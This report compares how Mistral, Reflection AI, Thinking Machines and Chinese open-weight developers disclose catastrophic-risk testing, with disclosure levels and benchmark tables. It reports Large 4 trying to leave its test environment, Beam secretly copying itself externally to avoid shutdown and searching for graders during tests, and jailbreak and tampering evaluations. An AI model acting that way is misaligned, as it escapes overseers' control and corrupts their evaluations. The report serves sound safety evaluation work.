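# Is sparse catastrophic-risk reporting distinctively Chinese? Mistral and other non-Chinese open-weight developers as a baseline

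## What counts as catastrophic-risk reporting, and why a non-Chinese comparison is needed

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model, because its developer has published its weights, the trained parameters that determine the model's output for a given input. Chinese companies make most of the strong open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a crowdsourced ranking of open-weight models from December 2025. Only two of the top 25 came from outside China: Large 3, from the French company Mistral, and gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI.

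Chinese developers also explain a good deal about how they build these models, usually in a technical report, a paper describing a model's design, training and performance. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), written for the US Congress, China's leading labs have published model details openly, with some exceptions. They mostly leave out catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reports that American companies publish findings from their tests for such risks, while Chinese companies do not announce theirs. The contrast is rough, since two of the four Chinese model families that Meinhardt and colleagues profiled came with some published safety testing, though in one case only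 in a later, peer-reviewed version of the report.

Observers often treat the thin reporting as distinctively Chinese and attribute it to Chinese regulation, commercial incentives or national-security pressure. Meinhardt and colleagues see some evidence that Chinese developers "may be less focused than their U.S. counterparts" on AI safety. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, goes further and traces the most significant risks of Chinese models to the country's political system. CNAS is writing about risk rather than reporting, but it too reasons from a developer's country to its safety record.

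Meinhardt and colleagues compare Chinese developers with American ones, but the best-known American developers keep their strongest models closed. If a French company that releases its model weights leaves out the same things, Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation. There is a hint of this in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the nonprofit, and three failed: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. But the grades average over 37 indicators, including watermarking and whistleblower policy, so they don't show what companies write about catastrophic risk when they release a model. We therefore need a baseline for how often comparable developers outside China also leave catastrophic risk out of their documents.

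### Refusing to help and being able to help

Besides the technical report, a developer may publish a model card, a shorter document on a model's properties, uses and limits. Long model cards that focus on safety are called system cards. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on "frontier risk" evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

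The safety results in these documents are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, while a dangerous-capability evaluation tests what the model could contribute to catastrophic harm. Suppose someone trying to grow a dangerous virus asks a model why the culture keeps dying. A refusal test records whether the model declines to answer. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether an answer from the model would get the culture growing again. Even a refusal rate of 100% or zero doesn't show whether the model could give useful help.

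Capability tests take more work. The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests such as open-ended questions about failed laboratory protocols and a benchmark built on errors from real laboratory work. Developers compare the model's scores with those of people, including experts. They also have to draw out the model's best performance, since a careless test will underrate it. The most demanding version is a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much better people perform with access to the model.

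The difference matters more for open weights. A company that serves a model through its own interface can keep the safeguards in place and watch for misuse, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. A refusal rate measured at release is therefore weak evidence of how modified copies will behave. Some developers try to address this with a tampering test, in which they deliberately weaken the model's safeguards and evaluate it again.

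### What a frontier safety framework contains

A test result leads to action only if the developer has decided in advance how to respond. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names the catastrophic risks it will watch for, sets capability thresholds, and commits to a response when a model reaches one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, divide the contents into four parts:

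- risk identification, which covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how each could turn into harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, where the developer states how much risk it will accept and turns that into measurable indicators;
- risk treatment, meaning security for the weights, safeguards against misuse and positive evidence of safety where those two fall short;
- risk governance, or who decides, who checks the decision and what the public gets to see.

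The core rule is that if a model's capability reaches a set level, its safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, the developer should pause development or deployment until they do.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, includes a worked example for cyberattacks. It sets the threshold at a model that succeeds half the time on offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights well enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing them. Before offering it to outsiders, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber capabilities. An open-weight developer cannot meet that last condition because it doesn't know who downloads the model, so it has to determine before release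 whether the model reaches the threshold.

METR's template covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), loss of control, and large-scale harmful manipulation. The first three are what this report means by catastrophic risk. The lists are deliberately short. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, argues in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that frameworks are most valuable where a model adds risk beyond what existing tools already allow and where the effects on public safety could be severe.

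Having a framework is a fairly weak standard. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" where an outsider would want to know whether they will stop.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

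Most of these frameworks go back to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to voluntary commitments. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserved in AGORA, they promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the following summit in France. They also promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to explain how they chose those thresholds and how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

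Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the AI Seoul Summit itself (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). More organisations joined afterwards, and the UK government had added them to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), by February 2025.

The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. That exception is wide, and no paragraph clearly requires a company to publish dangerous-capability results for each model it releases. A company could publish a framework and say almost nothing about a particular model, or test and report carefully without any framework. The comparison therefore needs to cover both whether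 a developer has a framework and how much it discloses about each model.

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published framework, none of them Chinese. Six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, and Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute from elsewhere. Little had changed for the main open-weight developers by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. It found no framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek and was still urging Mistral to publish one.

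### Four levels of disclosure

This report assigns each model's documents one of four levels so that they can be compared across developers. The levels were created for this report, and no developer or regulator uses them. The quotations in the right-hand column are invented and continue the virus example.

| Disclosure level | What the model's documents contain | What a developer might write |
|---|---|---|
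| 0 | Nothing on safety | (nothing) |
| 1 | Content-safety or refusal scores | "The model declined 97% of requests about weapons." |
| 2 | Dangerous capabilities, measured and presented as a risk | "With refusals removed, the model solved 40% of virology troubleshooting problems, which could help an attacker." |
| 3 | Such measurements, compared with a threshold that governs release | "We would withhold the weights at 60%." |

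Level 1 reporting ranges from a single refusal score to many pages of tests. It also includes results on content security (the control of prohibited or politically sensitive output), which is the main concern of China's rules for generative AI. A developer can therefore work hard on content security and still be at level 1.

Developers often advertise capabilities that would count as dangerous in another setting. For example, a high score for finding software flaws is a selling point for a coding model, but it is also evidence about the model's usefulness for cyberattacks. If a developer presents such a score only as a product strength, this report records it separately and does not count it as level 2. Otherwise any model with good coding results would count as having a risk assessment. The scores are still recorded because a developer that published one was able to measure the capability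 and did, which makes it harder to blame a missing risk section on the cost of testing.

The level applies to a model's documents, so one developer may reach different levels with different releases. It measures disclosure, not how dangerous the model is.

### How the comparison works

The comparison groups developers by whether they are Chinese and whether they have published a framework. Those named below are examples, grouped according to METR and the Future of Life Institute.

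| | Published framework | No published framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Not Chinese** | Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia | Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection AI |
| **Chinese** | None on METR's list | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI |

The comparison uses the level of reporting that open-weight releases reach in each cell. It excludes closed models because a company that reports fully on those may report almost nothing on its open-weight ones.

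Sparse reporting would look distinctively Chinese if, among developers without a framework, Mistral and its non-Chinese peers were at level 2 or 3 and the Chinese companies were at 0 or 1. If open-weight releases from all developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were at 0 or 1, sparse reporting would be typical of open weights. If developers without a framework reported little, whether Chinese or not, while non-Chinese developers with one reached level 2 or 3, sparse reporting would be typical of developers without a framework. The results may well be messier. For instance, Mistral could be at level 0 and some Chinese companies at level 1, which would count against the Chinese explanation more strongly than a tie would.

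The empty cell is a weakness because, without a Chinese company that has a framework, nobody can check whether having one changes what a Chinese developer reports. The nearest case is Shanghai AI Lab, a research institution, which published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The lab assessed a range of models and could not rule out that most of them fell in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, the middle band of its three-colour scale. So an institution in China can publish this kind of assessment, though a company with a product to sell may not find it as easy.

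Finding that companies with frameworks report more would also not show that the frameworks cause the reporting. Companies with large safety teams are probably more likely both to write a framework and to run the tests.

### Silence, size and capability

A model may have been tested for catastrophic risks even if its documentation doesn't mention them. A source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks internally. Other bodies test Chinese models too. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released safety and security evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine of them medium risk but anonymised most of its reported results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The Future of Life Institute has trouble telling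 poor transparency from poor practice at every company it grades, because companies control what they disclose. A lack of reporting from Mistral or DeepSeek therefore doesn't prove a lack of testing. Frameworks call for caution too, because, as Stelling and colleagues warn, a company may not do what it has committed to on paper.

Developers also differ in size and in how capable their models are. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues put Alibaba's parent group at about $380 billion and Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, at about $4 billion, so Alibaba can probably afford more testing. The gap in capability depends on the measure. Mistral Large 3 scored 1429 in the crowdsourced ranking, close to the leader's 1442, but on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations, it scored 40 against 66 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. A weaker model probably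 has less dangerous capability to report, which makes a missing evaluation less serious. Its developer can also argue that the Seoul commitments never required a threshold for it, because they apply only to "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

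## Mistral's safety documentation up to Large 4

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the most useful case for this comparison. It competes directly with the Chinese developers of large open-weight models and, like them, has no known frontier safety framework and reports little about safety. For Large 4, released in October 2026, it published a refusal rate and advertised strong cyber scores as a product feature, which puts the model at disclosure level 1. Its previous three main releases appear to be at level 0. No CBRN or loss-of-control evaluation by Mistral is known for any of the four.

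### From the first model to Medium 3.5

When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it argued for openness on the grounds that "community-backed model development is the surest path to fight censorship and bias". 404 Media quoted the line in a story about how readily the model gave detailed instructions for murder and ethnic cleansing.

Outsiders also found weak refusals in later models. The security vendor Enkrypt AI (2025) attacked two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which read images as well as text, with jailbreak prompts and manipulated images. About 68% of its harmful prompts drew unsafe content. It also found the Pixtral models 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN output than leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results measure compliance rather than capability, and ratios that large can arise simply because the comparison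 models almost never comply. Enkrypt AI also has a commercial interest in alarming results.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reported a more favorable result. It rated *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* "Very Good" on its French-language safety test, which includes prompts about indiscriminate weapons. But the rating covers the model and an output filter together, and anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave the filter off.

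The comparison starts with Large 3, which Mistral released on 2 December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people use and modify the model commercially. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) calls Large 3 "our most capable model to date". Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, gives detailed instructions for serving the model, with sample code. The company's separate governance page, *Mistral Large 3.0*, classes it as a "General Purpose AI Model", a category from EU law, and offers a downloadable archive of documentation.

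Nvidia's own card for the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, marks the training and testing data as undisclosed and refers readers to Mistral's card for benchmark results. It also advises anyone who builds the model into a product to test it further for safe deployment.

Small 4 followed on 16 March 2026. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) presents it as a single model that combines the reasoning, image and coding abilities of three earlier product lines. Nvidia's model card, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, again marks the collection of training data as undisclosed and leaves further testing to deployers.

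Medium 3.5, also from 2026, has 128 billion parameters and can run on four graphics processors, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. ConductAtlas, a site whose commentary on company documents seems to be automated, describes the model card as making whoever deploys the model responsible for safety.

All three models get a provisional level 0. The evidence is indirect, and a single refusal score in a model's card, or in the archive for Large 3, would raise that model to level 1.

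Mistral also withholds information unrelated to safety. In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored companies item by item on transparency. Its *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosure of its web crawler's name and how websites can opt out of it. This slightly complicates the comparison with the Chinese developers, whose omission of catastrophic risk stands out because they describe their training in detail. Mistral omits much about both, so its silence on risk may partly reflect a general reluctance to publish.

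### Three weeks between preview and release

On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. At first it was available only through Mistral's own interface. The company monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October.

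Mistral opened a second, private interface that gave leading cybersecurity firms and state authorities the same model with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told TechCrunch that the purpose was to make the open weights usable for defence but not for attacks, Inc. Russia reports.

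Testing a less restricted version is good practice because it gives better evidence about the modified copies that will eventually circulate. It is close to a tampering test, but in a full tampering test the testers would themselves retrain the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. "Limited moderation" may mean only that Mistral relaxed the filters around the model.

Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral promised at the preview to publish details of its safety tests, the model's architecture and the later stages of training. It released the weights on 29 October, two days late. Its comments that day about the outside testing were mostly positive about the product. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that the company said tests with governments and corporate users had helped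 improve the model's performance.

Mistral did concede that the model could make real attacks easier, and said it had adapted its safeguards in response, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports from the release post and the model card. The same article says that Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, has access to a specialised variant, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber capabilities. It reports no findings from either organisation, so readers don't learn what they managed to do with the model or how much it helped them.

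The schedule also limited what the testing could achieve. Mistral announced the release date before the partners had finished, and no account of the release mentions a result that would have led it to withhold the weights. Mistral also trained the model for three more weeks after the preview, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, so the partners began testing a weaker model than the one anyone can now download. Mistral may have tested the final version too, but the coverage doesn't mention it.

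### The 96.6% refusal rate

The main safety figure for Large 4 is a refusal rate of 96.6%, which Mistral calls the highest among open models. news.at describes it as the share of malicious requests about cyberattacks that the model declines, but iXBT describes it as the mean over three public benchmarks of harmful requests: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The first two mostly test whether a model will answer a harmful question, while AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out a harmful task in several steps with software tools. All three cover much more than cyberattacks. Both accounts could be right if Mistral used only the cyber-related requests in each benchmark, but then the figure would not cover requests about weapons.

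The mean could also hide a low score on one benchmark. Refusal rates of 99%, 99% and 91.8% would average 96.6%, and if the lowest were for AgentHarm, the model would be failing most often on agent tasks, where it can do the most. Mistral calculated the figure itself, and news.at points out that all the test results it cites come from Mistral.

The bigger difficulty is that Mistral also promotes the model for refusing less. Martin Gerke's *Large 4*, an article for the German site Hardwareluxx, reports that the model should decline security work considerably less often than closed frontier models. Mistral's reason, given in the launch post quoted in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, is that "defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real", and the safety filters of closed models can block that work.

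The complaint is fair, but it makes the refusal rate harder to interpret. A consultant hired by a company and a thief could send the same request for proof that a flaw in the company's login server is exploitable, and a model that helps the consultant will also help the thief. Refusal benchmarks consist largely of plainly malicious requests, so Large 4 could decline nearly all of them and still assist an attacker who describes the job as defence.

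### Cyber skill as a selling point

Mistral published far more about what Large 4 can do in cybersecurity than about what it refuses to do. It reported that the model solved 93% of the 40 security-competition challenges in Cybench, or about 37. Mistral also said the model solved 18 of 19 tasks within 40 minutes in another contest-style test. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 came second with 16, according to Gerke.

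Independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm whose Cyber Index averages three tests. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reproduces the firm's results for the preview version, and the table shows a selection of them.

| Model | Developer | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E-AA | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
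| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 56 | 79% | 63% | 26% |
| Large 4 Preview | Mistral | 50 | 82% | 51% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 50 | 74% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 33 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 29 | 1% | 58% | 27% |

Large 4 came first on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it. An attacker also needs to be able to reproduce the vulnerability. Large 4 came last of these five on the other two tests.

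OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored near zero because they declined some of the tasks. Mistral used such scores in its marketing as evidence that closed models fail defenders. ITPro and Computertrends both report the near-zero scores on Cybench, while the results in Tom's Hardware show them on CyberGym. On either test, they are little evidence of skill. GPT-6 Astra clearly beat Large 4 on the two tests where Astra did score, so Large 4 probably leads Astra on CyberGym because it was willing to do the task. Large 4 leads Xiaomi's model, which didn't refuse, by only three points.

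These results make Large 4 the hardest Mistral model to code. Mistral measured a dangerous capability and conceded that the model could make real attacks easier, but level 2 requires a developer to connect the two and present the measurement as a risk. The accounts of the launch and the release present the scores as reasons to buy the model and attach no number to the concession. Large 4 therefore stays at level 1, with its cyber results recorded separately, though a generous reader might give it level 2 for cyber alone.

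Mistral clearly does not meet Level 3, because it has named no score at which it would withhold the weights. Without one, Large 4's 93% on Cybench is hard to interpret. The overall score doesn't separate hard challenges from easy ones, so readers can't even tell whether the model meets the cyber threshold in METR's template.

### Nothing on weapons and one remark about control

Mistral appears to have reported nothing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Large 4. Neither news.at, which worked from the company's post and model card, nor ITPro mentions a test of whether the model could help someone obtain or make such a weapon. Some of the benchmarks behind the refusal rate may include requests about weapons, but they would still measure the model's willingness to help rather than its ability.

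The omission is hard to explain by a lack of money. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It had also just organised weeks of outside testing for cyber risks, and could have asked biosecurity specialists to test for biological risks.

The only remark on loss of control comes from Stock, who told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had expected this and been able to prevent it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. Cybernews adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have seen similar behaviour in their most advanced models and that both have restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems.

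To Mistral's credit, Stock volunteered this, but the remark leaves out almost everything an outsider would want to know: what the model was trying to do, how often it happened, how far it got and what stopped it. Trying to reach a blocked website to get a file needed for a task is very different from trying to disable monitoring. Stock's assurance also covers only Mistral's own test environment. People who download the weights will run the model in their own environments, some much less secure, and a fuller account of the incident could help them set those up.

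### Shieldstral and the safeguards that stay behind

Mistral warns that the protections around its own interface don't carry over to self-hosted copies, and that teams running the model locally have to add their own, iXBT reports. In August 2026 Mistral introduced a tool that can help with this, a three-billion-parameter safety classifier called Shieldstral, and published its weights.

A safety classifier is a smaller model that labels the user's request or the main model's answer as acceptable or harmful. The surrounding software then allows or blocks the message based on that label. Shieldstral handles images as well as text, and Mistral claims that it outperforms models up to seven times its size.

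A bank that runs Large 4 on its own servers could put Shieldstral in front of it to get some of the protection that customers of Mistral's interface have. Shieldstral is a small classifier with open weights, so the bank could use it without sending any data to Mistral. Mistral had already released a moderation model and configurable guardrails in March 2026 for customers who use its interface.

These protections work only if the operator wants them. Someone who downloads Large 4 to attack a hospital network can choose not to install Shieldstral, and because the classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, the model keeps all its capabilities. Since the classifier's weights are public, an attacker facing a service that uses Shieldstral can also practise on a private copy until a request gets past it. When the consultant and the thief send the same words, a classifier can't distinguish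 them any better than Large 4 can.

For open weights, Shieldstral mainly reduces accidental harm and casual misuse of products whose operators are careful. It does nothing against a determined attacker with a private copy of the weights, which is the case that matters most for catastrophic risk. Figures on its accuracy would be content-safety scores, so they wouldn't raise Large 4's disclosure level.

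### Two sets of commitments and no framework

Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025, but still had not done so in June 2026. The October coverage in news.at and ITPro mentions no framework either, although the release of a trillion-parameter model with advertised cyber skills would have been an obvious occasion to publish one.

Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in Europe Alternatives' directory of European software. Mistral's obligations under EU law for Large 4 depend partly on whether the model counts as posing systemic risk. News.at reports that the company's documents don't make the classification clear.

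Mistral could argue that the Seoul commitments don't cover Large 4 because it isn't "frontier AI" as they define it. The model scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind at least five Chinese open-weight models, and Mistral describes it as "closing the gap with frontier models", which implies that a gap remains. But Mistral also advertises Large 4 as one of the top five models in the world for cybersecurity, which makes it hard to argue that the model is too far behind to need a cyber threshold. The framework was also due long before Large 4 existed.

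### How Mistral's leaders see the risk

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, doesn't accept the premise of much catastrophic-risk reporting. Cybernews reports that after executives at American AI companies warned in September 2026 that AI could pose an existential threat, he dismissed such arguments as self-serving. He has a point about incentives, since fear of open models would help companies that sell closed ones. But Mistral profits when people don't share that fear, and neither side's motives show whether the danger is real. Mensch's view may help explain why the company has no framework, since it gives him little reason to spend money on measuring how close his models come to the danger.

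His colleagues make a positive case for open weights, which now rests on access rather than censorship. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Journal du Net that customers complain of limited or no access to closed models, and so can't use them to defend themselves. Mistral gives them a model that they own and can use without limits. Stock added that cutting off a model becomes much harder once copies of its weights have spread across the internet. The United States did temporarily restrict the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models in June 2026, according to iXBT. Stock also argues that outsiders can check an open model more easily, Inc. Russia reports. This is true, and it partly makes up for thin documentation, though the checking happens after the weights are public.

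"I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist", Stock said on the day of the release. He added that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access", which CNA takes to mean both that nobody can cut users off and that anyone can use the model. Stock's argument for openness is also the strongest argument for testing models before release, because Mistral can't withdraw the weights if someone later finds a dangerous capability in them.

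Mistral argues that attackers already have what they need. In the launch post, as quoted by ITPro, it wrote that they "increasingly jailbreak" the closed models, so defenders need equally strong tools without the same refusals. Mistral could also have pointed out that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was already available for download and scored higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index, and that Mistral itself has offered customers Z.ai's GLM 5.3 since August. If attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, releasing Large 4 adds little to the danger and gives defenders another option.

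This argument is reasonable for cyber risks, and the independent scores partly support it. It is weakest on CyberGym, where Large 4 did better than any model already available. To make the same argument for biological and chemical weapons, Mistral would need to compare Large 4 with the models that people can already download, and it has not published such a comparison.

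## Smaller open developers outside China

Mistral alone is too small a baseline, so this comparison also considers labs outside China that don't belong to a large technology company and have recently released a general-purpose open-weight model. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, both American start-ups, qualify. So do Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that makes the OLMo models. LG AI Research, the South Korean developer of EXAONE, is a borderline case because it belongs to the LG conglomerate.

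The comparison assigns disclosure levels only to Reflection AI (level 3) and Thinking Machines (level 2), both well above Mistral. This is surprising if one expects small open labs to say little about catastrophic risk, but the sample is only two labs, and Cohere, Ai2 and LG have not been coded.

### Beam's four risk ratings

Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, is Reflection AI's first open-weight release. It shipped on 16 October 2026, according to FutureSearch. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) devotes about forty pages to safety. The company rates the model in four categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It has no separate category for radiological or nuclear weapons.

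Beam is rated "Limited" in all four categories under the company's Open Safety Framework. This means that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or add materially to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. In cyber offence, for example, "Critical" means that the model contributes decisively to a severe attack on critical infrastructure, or to a broad weakening of defences, that attackers could not have achieved with models already available to them.

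Beam reaches level 3 because Reflection AI ties these ratings to its decision to release the weights. A strict reader might prefer level 2, because the company never says what score would have cost Beam its Limited rating.

### What the biology tests found

The biological section is the most detailed. Reflection AI ran Beam and twelve other open-weight models through the same tests, three times each. Four of the tests measure knowledge, and each has a reference score based on human experts' performance.

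| Test | Subject | Beam | Expert reference | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 48.5% | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 52% | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61% | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

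Beam beat the expert reference on all four tests. Among the thirteen models, it ranked eighth on the two general tests, tied for third in virology, and came first on the test about dangerous pathogens, where the top five models were within a point of each other. The tests consist of written questions, and Reflection AI cautions that the results don't show how much the model would improve anyone's work in a laboratory.

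Two further tests gave the models software tools and a longer task. In one, the model had to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could order and reassemble. Beam succeeded in 82.1% of its completed attempts and came eleventh. In the other, the model had to disguise a sequence from the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Beam averaged 27.9%, again coming eleventh, but its best of three attempts averaged 51.6%, the fifth-highest result. The best-of-three score is arguably more relevant because an attacker can try more than once.

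Beam also declined 64.6% of 398 high-risk biological requests, second only to Meta's Muse Glimmer, while ten of the thirteen models declined 35.9% or less. It still failed to refuse more than a third of the requests related to catastrophic harm. A developer reporting at level 1 could have advertised the second-best refusal rate among the thirteen models and omitted that the same model scored highest on dangerous pathogens.

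Reflection AI then ran a small human uplift trial in which twenty people without a scientific or technical background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Half worked with Beam and half with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An expert graded the plans against fourteen indicators. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one participant who scored 56 accounts for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

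Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but that conclusion is hard to draw from this trial. Every participant used an AI model, so the trial can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but can't measure what either adds to a web search. One novice in ten reached 56 with Kimi K3, which isn't obviously reassuring, since a catastrophe might need only one capable person. The company also acknowledges that the sample is tiny, that the difference isn't statistically significant, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It is now in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

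### Chemistry, cyber offence and loss of control

The chemical rating is based on less evidence. Besides outside testing, Reflection AI relies on one public multiple-choice benchmark of 408 questions. Beam scored 62.4%, towards the lower end of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. The benchmark leaves out the most sensitive knowledge by design, so the score is weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through making a weapon.

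Reflection AI tested Beam's cyber-offence ability on 50 hacking challenges from Irregular, a security-testing firm that keeps them private so that models can't have memorised the solutions. Beam worked alone, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, and failed the single expert challenge. Unlike Mistral, Reflection AI presents such scores as evidence about what an attacker could do, so they count towards level 2.

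In the report's loss-of-control tests, an automated auditor put Beam through 16 scenarios, 20 times each. Every scenario gave the model an ordinary job and an unforced opportunity to weaken some control over itself. Beam never clearly resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight, but it committed a clear violation in about 30% of the audits that tested whether it would keep running without permission.

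All of those violations came from one scenario, in which Beam learned that its operators would shut it down permanently before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so that the copy could finish, and it never disclosed this. It had usually acknowledged in its reasoning that the export wasn't allowed. If the category's three scenarios each supplied a similar number of usable audits, Beam did this in roughly nine out of ten runs of this scenario.

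Reflection AI considers these rates low and stresses that Beam was trying to finish the task rather than preserve itself. That motive is only modestly reassuring, because an operator would have to deal with an unauthorised copy either way. But the company describes what the model tried to do, how often and under what circumstances, so readers can judge the behaviour for themselves. Mistral's one remark about Large 4 trying to leave its test environment gives them too little detail to do so.

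The company found that Beam's outputs rarely mention being tested, except in jailbreak tests, and takes this as a sign that its evaluations are reasonably realistic. But during the DNA tasks, Beam searched its environment for files that might contain graders, rubrics or expected answers, though it found nothing useful. Beam was presumably treating the tasks as a possible test, so its good behaviour in other tests deserves some suspicion.

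### What Thinking Machines tested

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. Like Reflection AI, the company treats catastrophic risk as a question to settle before release. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests of what Inkling knows about CBRN weapons and offensive cybersecurity, and whether it can apply that knowledge in realistic settings.

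It also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and the treatment of vulnerable users.

Thinking Machines took an important step beyond Reflection AI by testing what its model could do after tampering. Its *Inkling Model Card* describes variants of the model with refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate what Inkling could do without its safeguards. The company also fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities. The contents list of the Beam report has headings for outside tests of adversarial robustness, prompt injection and cyber skill, but none for tests of a retrained copy.

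*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as necessary for judging the real-world risk of open weights. The omission matters less for Beam's biology scores, because Beam refused only 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and leaving those out raises its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. It matters more for cyber offence, because Reflection AI kept material such as exploit collections and malware source code out of the training data, and anyone with the weights can train the model on it afterwards.

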